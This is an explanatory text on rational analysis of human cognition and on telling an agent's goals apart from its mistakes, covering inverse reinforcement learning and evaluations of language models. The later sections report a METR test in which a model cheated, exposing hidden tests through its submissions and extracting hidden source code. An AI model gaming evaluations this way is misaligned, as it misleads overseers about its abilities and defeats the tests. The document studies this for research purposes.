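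To see whether it is worth asking the sick person what he ate, suppose that 10% of people have eaten tripe, and that 10% of those who haven't feel sick anyway. You think it equally likely that tripe always makes people sick and that it has no effect. If it always makes people sick, then out of 100 people, 10 tripe eaters and 9 others feel sick, so 10 of the 19 sick people (53%) have eaten tripe. If it has no effect, only 10% of sick people have eaten it.

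Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(H) log₂ P(H)

where the sum covers the rival hypotheses H. Two equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. If the sick person says he has eaten tripe, the probability that tripe is to blame rises from 50% to 84%, and your uncertainty falls to 0.63 bits. If he says he hasn't, the probability falls to 34% and your uncertainty is 0.93 bits. The overall chance that he has eaten tripe is 31%, so

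expected gain = 1 − (0.31 × 0.63 + 0.69 × 0.93) ≈ 0.16 bits

The table gives the same calculation for the other three people. It also gives the average gains that Oaksford and Chater calculated for a range of cases in which both properties are rare, and how often people chose each card in 34 versions of the task with 845 participants.

| Person | Gain in this example (bits) | Oaksford and Chater's average gain | Participants who chose the matching card |
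|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | 0.76 | 0.76 | 89% |
| Feels sick | 0.16 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Feels well | 0.05 | 0.09 | 25% |
| Hasn't eaten tripe | 0 | 0 | 16% |

The gains fall in the same order as people's choices. The person who feels well could refute the hypothesis, but few people eat tripe, so she will almost certainly say she hasn't, and you will learn very little.

This result depends on tripe eating and sickness both being rare. If half of all people had eaten tripe, and half of the others felt sick anyway, asking the well person would gain 0.31 bits and asking the sick person only 0.02. Oaksford and Chater argue that the properties in everyday claims about causes are normally rare. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen later reported that people tend to assume rarity when they hear an "if... then" statement. This is useful support because it doesn't come from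 the card choices the assumption is supposed to explain.

Jonathan Evans and David Over objected that Oaksford and Chater had used the wrong measure of information, and Donald Laming argued that a correct analysis of this kind would agree with logic after all. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure answered Evans and Over's objection, and that their approach made sense both as a standard for reasoning and as an account of how people reason.

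A more basic problem is that, in the version with circles, the experimenters asked about four particular cards, not about cards in general. The card showing a circle on the right is useless for answering that question. People may therefore be giving a good answer to a different question, one they meet far more often in daily life. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether we are assessing their habits or how well they followed the instructions. Even under the model, not every participant chose rationally. About one in six chose the card that gives no information, which Oaksford and Chater put down to some people doing no proper analysis.

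### The best program a machine can run

Rational analysis assumes few limits on computing, so it can't explain errors that arise because thinking takes time or effort. AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to build rational machines. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe a chess program that will always find the right move eventually but may take 10^50 times too long.

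One response is to work out how much thought each decision is worth. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. But working out how long to think also takes time, and may be harder than the original problem.

Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by assessing whole programs instead of single decisions. Let L(M) be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on that machine in environment E. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

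the l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E)

They illustrate their theory with a mail-sorting machine. In a much simpler version of their example, suppose the machine can run only two programs. The careful one takes three seconds to read an address and gets 98% right, while the quick one takes one second and gets 90% right. Suppose also that a letter arrives every second and the machine misses any that arrive while it is busy. In three seconds, the careful program sorts an average of 0.98 letters correctly and the quick one sorts 2.7. The quick program is therefore bounded-optimal, even though it misreads some addresses that the machine could have read correctly. If a letter arrives only every three seconds, the careful program is better.

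Unlike full rationality, this is a standard that a real machine can always meet, because it is set by the best program the machine can run. But the machine may be running a different program. Someone has to write the best one, or evolution or learning has to find it, and neither evolution nor learning is sure to do so.

Simon argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should respect the limits of real decision-makers. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means setting a level that counts as good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five.

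Satisficing is a method of choosing, whereas bounded optimality is a standard for judging methods. The difference matters when we ask how high to set the level. Suppose a woman gives flats scores from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each viewing costs her the equivalent of 2 points. If the best flat so far scores A, the next has a chance of (100 − A)/100 of being better, and if it is better, it will on average be better by (100 − A)/2. Another viewing is therefore worthwhile if

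(100 − A)² / 200 > 2

which is true as long as A is below 80. If a viewing costs 8 points, she should accept anything above 60. A woman who settles for 70 because that is what she had hoped for is satisficing in both cases, but her level isn't the best one in either.

Russell and Subramanian accept that Simon's work is useful for describing real decision-makers, but they object that it produced no general account of which design is best. Researchers had calculated the best level at which to stop searching for certain problems, but they hadn't compared satisficing with different kinds of program. Satisficing can still be the best design, as it is for the flat hunter who stops at 80. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof by Andrew Caplin and colleagues that it is bounded-optimal for certain problems where gathering information uses up resources.

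### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. They start, as Anderson did, with the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. They then suggest which basic operations the mind can perform and what each costs, and look for the strategy that maximises

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

Researchers judge a strategy partly by what else the person could have done with the same time and attention. If the best strategy doesn't match what people do, the researchers revise their account of the problem or of the mind's limits and repeat the analysis.

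Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies for most everyday decisions. They don't expect these strategies to be perfect, since the processes that find them have limits too. People therefore don't have to solve the equation in their heads, which would usually take more effort than it saved.

They also allow an analysis to end in failure. Once researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model the mind's real limits, they may stop, even if people still behave quite differently from the model. That mismatch would be some evidence that people don't make the best use of their resources in that task. Without this provision, researchers would have to keep revising the model until it matched people's behaviour, so no analysis could end in failure.

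Papers on the approach differ in how much they claim about human rationality. In a summary of his own research, Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as thinking with strategies that make the best use of limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths are more cautious, calling resource rationality a "methodological device" for turning assumptions into models and saying it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

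### Why estimates stay close to where they started

Their best-developed example is the anchoring bias. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they have just seen, called the anchor, and adjust it too little.

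Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) modelled this adjustment with a standard method from statistics. The estimate starts at the anchor and changes in small random steps that tend towards more plausible values. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters. But the early steps bring most of the improvement, so someone with limited time may do best to stop while the estimate is still biased towards the anchor.

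A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose an estimate starts 10 units off, each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error, and each step costs as much as 0.5 units of error. After n steps the total loss is

10 × 0.8^n + 0.5n

| Steps | Remaining error | Total loss if a step costs 0.5 | Total loss if a step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.12 | 6.62 | 8.12 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 6.10 | **8.10** |
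| 5 | 3.28 | 5.78 | 8.28 |
| 6 | 2.62 | 5.62 | 8.62 |
| 7 | 2.10 | **5.60** | 9.10 |
| 8 | 1.68 | 5.68 | 9.68 |

If a person counts the effort of each step as equal to 0.5 units of error, it is best to stop after 7 steps, with an error of about 2.1, because the eighth step would remove only 0.42 units. If a second person counts each step as equal to 1 unit, it is best to stop after 4 steps, with an error of about 4.1. An observer who ignored the effort of thinking would call both people biased, and would call the second badly biased.

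*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder et al., 2017) lists ten findings that its full model explains. It cites experiments in which people adjusted their estimates less when they were short of time, had something else to think about or had drunk alcohol. Americans asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F and work downwards. When people come up with their own anchor like this, paying them for accuracy makes them adjust more. Payment often fails to help when the experimenter supplies the anchor, and one set of experiments suggested that it helps only if people know which way to adjust.

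The model explains why people stop adjusting too soon better than it explains why they start from a random number. Lieder and his co-authors point out that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is more or less than 65 probably has a reason for mentioning 65. This is a plausible defence of using the number as a clue, but it is less convincing when people have just watched a wheel produce it, or when it is part of their own social security number, which has also worked as an anchor.

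### What a free cost can explain

The worked example also shows the danger of this kind of explanation, which is that for any remaining error between 0 and 10, we can find a cost per step that makes it roughly the best the person could manage. Suppose we see only that someone's estimate ended up 2.1 units off. That error is optimal if we assume a cost per step between 0.42 and 0.52. If the estimate had been 4.1 units off, we could assume a cost between 0.82 and 1.02, and if she hadn't adjusted it at all, a cost above 2.

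If we choose the cost after seeing the error, we have only redescribed the error. The model is more informative if we estimate the cost once and keep it fixed. With a cost of 0.5, doubling the penalty for each unit of error should lead her to take 10 steps instead of 7 and finish about 1.1 units off. The model has failed if her behaviour doesn't change.

Moving the anchor is another useful test. Suppose she starts 20 units off instead of 10. If she can tell how far off she is, she should take 10 steps and again finish about 2.1 units off. If she can't tell and takes her usual 7 steps, she will finish 4.2 units off. Lieder and his co-authors cite experiments that suggest the bias does grow with the distance between the anchor and the truth, at least at first. So the simple model can be right only if people choose how much to adjust without knowing how much they need to. That makes sense, because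 someone who knew she was exactly 20 units off wouldn't need to estimate.

### The critics and the Bayesians

Oaksford and Chater's model and the anchoring model are both Bayesian, meaning they assume that people combine what they already believe with new evidence roughly as probability theory requires. Critics have objected to Bayesian models in general, for reasons that also apply to assumptions about the resources thinking uses.

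In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone. They compared these attempts to behaviourism, which also set aside the processes inside the head. In their view, most Bayesian models had too few constraints, because researchers ignored evidence about mental processes and seldom measured the environment they assumed. Jones and Love wanted psychologists to keep using Bayesian models but combine them with theories of how the mind carries out its calculations.

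In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Nick Chater, Noah Goodman and four other Bayesians replied that the position under attack would deserve the criticism, but that nobody held it. They argued that Bayesians already studied mental processes, paid attention to the environment when data were available, and compared rival models. The examples above partly support each side. Anderson and Schooler counted real headlines and messages, but Oaksford and Chater first assumed that causes and effects are rare and defended the assumption afterwards. Resource-rational analysis follows much of Jones and Love's advice, since it has to specify which operations the mind performs.

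A Bayesian modeller has to assume what people believe before they see the evidence, how they interpret it and what they are trying to achieve. In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that modellers adjust these assumptions after seeing the results, so that they can present almost any behaviour as optimal. They added that simpler, non-Bayesian theories usually predict the same data just as well.

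Research on perceived speed shows how the adjustment can happen. Low-contrast patterns often appear to move more slowly than they really do, and a popular Bayesian explanation is that people expect most things to move slowly and rely on this expectation when they can't see well. But in some experiments, fast patterns seemed to move faster at low contrast. A modeller can fit this result by changing the assumed expectation or the assumed noise in the visual system.

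Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and two colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs* that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what the models were for. They said a Bayesian model helps researchers work out what a set of assumptions implies, and using one doesn't commit researchers to saying people are optimal. They also distinguished the general framework, which nobody could refute with one experiment, from particular models, which can fail. This is close to Maynard Smith's defence of optimality models in biology, and it has the same limit. If a good fit doesn't mean people are optimal, nobody can use a good fit to rebut psychologists who say people reason badly.

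In *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the large literature on tasks in which people's perceptual judgements fall short of the best possible. They did so because defenders of optimality had complained that critics focused on a few weak papers. They found eight kinds of shortfall. For example, people set poor thresholds for saying they have seen something, give the wrong weight to different sources of information, and misjudge how confident they should be. Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and instead build detailed models that explain it across many tasks.

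Lieder and Griffiths discuss another shortfall, which is that people balance speed and accuracy poorly. In a typical experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and decide whether more are moving left or right. They earn a point for each correct answer and can start the next trial as soon as they have answered. Lieder and Griffiths report that people in such tasks take longer to answer than they should to earn the most points per second. This is a problem for the view that human errors come from sensibly saving time, because here people lose points by being too careful. A defender could say that people value being right for its own sake, which may be true but adds another adjustable quantity to the explanation.

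In a commentary called *Credo for optimality*, Alan Stocker agreed with Rahnev and Denison that labelling behaviour optimal or suboptimal isn't very useful. But he argued that researchers had found many of their best models by assuming optimality, and that they should try adding realistic limits to the assumption before abandoning it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because a researcher can use the assumption to arrive at a model and then judge the model only by how well it predicts what people do in other tasks.

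### Measuring the costs

A resource-rational explanation can be tested when evidence about the penalty it assumes for using more resources comes from somewhere other than the error it is meant to explain. Experimenters can set that penalty themselves. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2017), Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues controlled what people knew about a quantity, charged them separately for time and for error, and let them refine their estimates for as long as they liked. In two experiments, people adjusted their estimates less from the starting value, or anchor, when the charge for time was higher, and more when the charge for error was higher. This happened whether they had chosen the anchor themselves or the experimenters had provided it.

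These results are evidence against the idea that anchoring is a fixed defect, unaffected by costs and rewards. They are weaker evidence that people adjust by the best amount, since someone who always adjusted by half that amount could respond to costs and rewards in the same directions. They also don't show how much people want to avoid further thought when they aren't charged for it.

A better method is to measure a person's limits in one task and use them to predict what she will do in another. OECS describes a 2024 study by Cvetomir Dimov, John Anderson and Shawn Betts, who measured how precisely people moved in simple tasks. They then predicted differences in how the same people played a fast video game by assuming that each player made the best choices given their measured precision. For instance, an imprecise player might avoid a risky manoeuvre that a precise one should attempt. Because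 the researchers had already measured the players' precision, they couldn't adjust it later to make poor play look optimal.

Assumptions about how much effort thinking takes could be tested in a similar way. When one option wins 70% of the time and another 30%, people often choose them in about those proportions. This wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always choosing the better option would win 70%. Edward Vul and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people may imagine very few possible outcomes before choosing, because imagining more isn't worth the time. Someone who imagines one outcome and acts on it will choose in these proportions. If the amount of effort assumed in explaining a woman's anchoring also predicted how many outcomes she imagines here, the assumption would be much harder to dismiss as an invention.

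Artificial systems may help, because researchers can measure how much they compute. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues compared people with a reasoning model in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). Across seven kinds of reasoning task, the model wrote more intermediate text on the problems that took people longer. The length of that text could serve as an independent estimate of how much work a problem requires. The correlation doesn't show that people or models use the right amount of effort, since it could still appear if both worked too long on hard problems.

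Researchers have also begun to use these methods on the networks themselves. McCoy and colleagues' predictions about GPT-4 and ciphers were close to a rational analysis, with text prediction as the goal and the internet as the environment. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues added a penalty for complexity. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on mixtures of related problems. A network could memorise the problems it had seen or learn a general method for the whole family. Memorising becomes more complicated as the number of problems grows, because there is more to store.

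Wurgaft and colleagues assumed that training balances how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. Without looking at the weights, they could predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. They also predicted, and then found, that networks trained on more varied problems take disproportionately longer to switch from the general method to memorising. Confirming a prediction this way is better evidence than fitting a known bias. But the networks were small, the problems were artificial, and the researchers fitted some of the numbers in their formula to the networks' behaviour.

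For a commercial language model, part of the penalty for using resources may be documented. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths trained models with a reward for useful reasoning and a penalty for its length, and the models wrote less without losing accuracy. Anyone explaining a short answer from such a model knows how much its trainers penalised each extra word. Knowing this would also help explain why some models gave up on long Tower of Hanoi problems. If their developers had penalised long answers, stopping early might have been a good policy under the training conditions. Otherwise, the explanation that the models stopped early to limit their writing would need other support.

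## Telling an AI system's goals apart from its mistakes

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The result was about 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers scored the runs in which the model cheated.

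Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model put code into its trial submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond what the test can reliably measure, because its longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Discarding the runs gives 71 hours but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

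A run in which a model cheated was a failure if the model was trying to solve the task as set, but a success if it was trying to get the highest score. We therefore need to know the goal before we can call the cheating a mistake, but our main evidence about the goal is the model's behaviour.

### Working backwards from choices to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out goals from behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each possible outcome, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Researchers have used the inverse method to study animals and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to define.

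The method needs an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three common ones. One is that the agent always acts optimally. Another is that it maximises a combination of reward and randomness in its own choices. The third, Boltzmann rationality, is that it makes mistakes but is more likely to choose better options. For a single choice, this gives the rule

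P(a) ∝ exp(β u(a))

where u(a) is how much the agent values option a, and β measures how reliably it chooses what it values. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the best option.

Suppose a system chooses A over B 80% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other gives

exp(β[u(A) − u(B)]) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

β[u(A) − u(B)] = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

We can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from the observations. If β is 1, the system values A 1.39 units more than B, and if β is 2, 0.69 units more. This uncertainty matters little, because the system prefers A either way. But β could also be negative, which would mean the system tends to choose whatever it values less. If β is −1, it values B 1.39 units more than A. The system may also have no preference and simply contain an instruction to output A four times in five.

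| Explanation | What the system prefers | Chance of choosing A | What it would choose if it made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximiser | A | 80% | A every time |
| Perverse chooser | B | 80% | B every time |
| Fixed pattern | Neither | 80% | Either, since neither is a mistake |

Any of these explanations is enough for predicting the system's next choice, but someone who wants to help the system achieve its goals has to decide between them.

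Watching more choices can test the rule without showing which option the system prefers. Suppose the system also chooses B over C by 2 to 1. The rule then predicts that it will choose A over C by 8 to 1, or about 89% of the time. If it does, the rule looks more plausible, but a perverse chooser would produce the same odds. We could try paying the system to choose B. But if it switched, we would have to assume that it isn't perverse about payments too before we could conclude that it wants the payment.

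Even an observer who knows how an agent chooses may be unable to identify its goal. A woman who always drives to work by the fastest route may enjoy driving fast or hate being late. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this ambiguity from misspecification, where the observer has the wrong model of how the agent chooses. They also point out that neither problem need matter to someone who only wants a machine to imitate the driver, since it can copy her route without anyone knowing why she takes it.

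Mistakes sometimes make an agent's goal easier to see. The 2021 paper *Human irrationality* gives an example in which an agent could risk falling into a hole to reach one of two prizes. A rational agent will keep away from the hole whichever prize it values more, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it prefers. An over-optimistic agent will take the risk and head for the prize it prefers, but an observer can learn from this only if they know that the agent is over-optimistic.

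### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a preference for simple explanations can rule out the perverse chooser and similar cases as needlessly complicated.

They divide an agent into a planner and a reward. The planner p takes the reward R and produces a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner and reward fit the agent if

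p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help. Every possible reward still fits, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. Three of the pairs that fit are especially crude:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
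- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If we explained Stich's astronaut by saying that he wants to do whatever he does, we would have to conclude that he wanted to set his controls wrongly. We would like a preference for simplicity to rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue as follows:

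1. A program that describes any fitting planner and reward needs only a short addition to produce π. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself.
2. A program that describes π needs only a short addition to produce any of the three crude pairs. They are therefore only slightly more complex than π.
3. So no fitting pair, including the true one, can be much simpler than the crude pairs.

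At best, then, the true pair is about as simple as explanations that are obviously wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much more complex, because it has to describe each of a person's biases in detail. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a description of the "reasonable" pair would have to include judgements that nobody could infer from the behaviour. This part of the argument is plausible, but they offer it only as a conjecture.

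If a planner and a reward fit an agent's behaviour, the reversed reward fits it equally well when paired with a planner that does the opposite of what that reward recommends. The program for the second pair is only a few symbols longer, so simplicity gives us little reason to think that someone wants money rather than that she wants to be poor and is extremely bad at achieving that.

Those few symbols might still matter, because in the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each additional binary digit in a program halves the explanation's probability. If reversing the goal took ten extra digits, the reversed explanation would start out about a thousand times less likely. But the number of digits depends on the programming language, and some languages could make the reversed description shorter. The theorem assumes a "reasonable" language in which these operations are short, and Armstrong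 and Mindermann acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to tell an agent's goals from its mistakes, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what the agent probably wants or what counts as approximately rational. The observer cannot learn these from behaviour alone, however much of it they see. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about interpreting a stranger's language. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone wants and where she went wrong.

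Armstrong and Mindermann object to relying on resource-rational analysis to tell goals apart from mistakes. They argue that it would be extremely difficult to use this way in practice, and that it would assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. That is a bad assumption. For example, if we assumed that a couple using contraception wanted to leave as many descendants as possible, we would have to call their sensible decision a serious mistake.

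### Learning biases from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few extra assumptions would be enough to tell an agent's goals apart from its mistakes. They describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. She probably underestimated the work. But an observer who thinks she cares too much about short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An AI assistant that reached the same conclusion might harm her by deleting her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

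Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around small grids where some squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others misjudged the risk of slipping off course, looked only a few steps ahead, or could be tempted by smaller rewards nearby. Each type also had a noisy version. The researchers knew every agent's goals, so they could check whether a neural network inferred them correctly.

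The network tried to learn how each agent planned, on the assumption that the agent planned in the same way on every grid. One version of the method first studied 7,000 examples in which the researchers told it the rewards. Another received no rewards but started with an approximately optimal planner and adjusted it to fit the agent. The researchers then worked out how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals:

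| What the method assumed | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| The rewards in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal, with details to learn | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 2.6% |

Learning an agent's biases worked better on average than assuming perfect or noisy rationality. But it failed almost completely when the network started with no information about what the agent wanted or how well the agent planned, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

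This failure is especially interesting because the same version was good at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves. The version that started with a near-optimal planner predicted only 64%, although it had inferred the agent's goals far better. Accurate prediction can therefore be poor evidence that an observer has found the right goal. (Neither score is as low as it looks, since an agent often has several equally good moves.)

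Using a neural network as the planner also introduced errors. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning method recovered goals worth 98.1% of the available reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Although the exact method assumed that every agent was optimal, it still scored over 96% for four of the five types of biased agent without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest that an observer who wrongly assumes perfect planning can still tell where an agent wanted to go if the agent eventually reaches the best square. But the exact method scored only 8.7% when the agent was optimal apart from random mistakes, probably because it had to treat every mistake as a sign of what the agent wanted.

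These were simple simulated agents, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to people. The assumption that an agent plans the same way everywhere is also much safer for a simulated agent on a grid than for a person, who may be careful with money but reckless on a motorbike.

### How far a small error can mislead

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how wrong an observer's model of how an agent chooses can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank every possible policy in the same order, and a distance of 0.5 means they are almost unrelated.

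Using the wrong positive value of β is harmless on this measure, because the observer misjudges how strong the agent's preferences are but still ranks policies correctly. Mistakes about the discount rate, which determines how much less an agent values later rewards, are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that for any error in the discount rate, however small, the distance can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 or exceed it. The same is true of errors about how actions change the agent's surroundings.

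A simple example suggests how this can happen. Suppose a woman accepts a deal that costs her 900 units of satisfaction today and brings her 1,001 tomorrow. If she values tomorrow's satisfaction at 0.9 times today's, the deal is worth

0.9 × 1,001 − 900 = 0.9

An observer who thinks the figure is 0.89 will calculate that the deal is worth −9.1. To explain why she accepted, he has to suppose that something else about it gives her at least 9.1 units, which is about ten times what the deal is worth to her. His tiny error about the future has this large effect because it applies to large amounts that almost cancel out.

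Small changes in behaviour can also reverse the inferred goal. If a system chooses A over B 501 times in a thousand, the noisy-choice rule implies that it slightly prefers A, but if it chooses A 499 times, the rule implies that it slightly prefers B. Skalse and Abate's distance measure ignores the overall strength of preferences, so it treats these goals as complete opposites even though both preferences are slight. The reversal is therefore less alarming for a single choice, but a machine that went on to pursue the wrong goal vigorously could still do a lot of damage.

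Because these theorems concern what an observer can guarantee, they show that bad cases exist but not that most inferences fail. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid some of the bad cases by considering a narrower range of rewards, as long as it still includes the true one. Their longer paper also mentions experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors but better models reduced them. Improving a model of someone's biases is therefore worthwhile even if we can't make it perfect.

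### Fixing the goal in advance

Another approach is to choose a goal first and measure how far a system falls short of it. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, do this for language models. They argue that a model may fail to act on its values even if training has given it the right ones. They call the shortfall rational value risk:

risk = expected utility of rational answers − expected utility of the model's answers

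On mathematics and programming problems, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and any other answer 0. A rational system is expected to answer every problem correctly, so the risk is the model's error rate. In conversational tasks, an AI judge compares each answer with a reference answer and awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

Qian and He tested models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Tülu 3 families, along with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, and usually collected 64 answers to each question. The largest Qwen model had a risk of 0.042 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.885 on MathArena, which uses competition problems. GPT-5.5's risk on MathArena was 0.431 and GPT-5.2's was 0.510. With only 60 competition problems, both of these figures had a margin of error of about 0.11, so the difference may be due to chance.

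Training on preferences between answers reduced the smaller Tülu model's risk on GSM8K from 0.412 to 0.142, but its risk on MathArena stayed at about 0.99. Taking a vote among several answers also helped. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the Llama model's risk fell from 0.451 with two votes to 0.212 with 32, which suggests that many of its errors were random.

"Irrationality" is a misleading name for much of what these figures measure. A student who can't solve an olympiad problem may be reasoning as well as she can, and the tests weren't designed to distinguish a lack of competence from a failure to use it. Some answers also didn't follow the required format. On MATH, about 28% of the Llama model's answers didn't have the final result in a box, as instructed, and another 25% were wrong. The main tests also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

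Conversations have no answer key, so Qian and He used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to stand in for a rational one. On the UltraFeedback collection of prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.713 and the smaller Qwen model 0.504, giving a risk of 0.208 after rounding. When the Qwen model acted as the judge, its risk was only 0.034, so the choice of judge made the same model look about six times as irrational.

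On another set of prompts, the largest Qwen model, judging for itself, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its risk was −0.002. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a negative risk would be impossible if the standard were the best achievable. The outside judge was another DeepSeek model and may have preferred answers like its own. No human judges checked the results, and Qian and He accept that collecting more verdicts can't correct a biased judge.

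Even with a perfect judge, the method wouldn't show what goal a model has. Suppose a model has learned from human ratings to sound confident. If we score it for accuracy, its confident wrong answers will look irrational, although they may serve its learned goal very well. We could call the whole shortfall irrationality only if we already knew that the model's goal was accuracy.

METR's figure of 11.3 hours also depends on a standard set in advance, which is that the model must complete the task within the rules. This standard is sensible for a customer who wants working software, regardless of what GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to do.

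### What other evidence could settle

Looking at how a system reaches its choices can sometimes distinguish between goals that would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand.

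If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which of two versions she was. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above a half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is *below* a half. Either version would explain her choice, but only the first is trying to win. We would still have to check that the number labelled "chance of winning" represents that, and the numbers inside a neural network have no labels.

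A run in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated has at least three possible explanations. The model may have misunderstood the rules, it may have understood them and pursued a higher score anyway, or training may have left it with a habit of using certain shortcuts whenever they are available. Changing the instructions would help test the first explanation. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If a clear ban stopped the cheating, misunderstanding would be a reasonable explanation, but if the model could state the ban correctly and still broke it, the cheating would need a different explanation.

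Researchers could check training records to see whether the model had earned rewards for similar shortcuts. If it had, we would expect it to use them again, whether it was pursuing a high score or repeating a habit. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give it an unfamiliar test in which the old shortcut lowers the score and a new one raises it. A model pursuing a high score should abandon the old shortcut if it understands the change, while a model acting from habit should keep using it.

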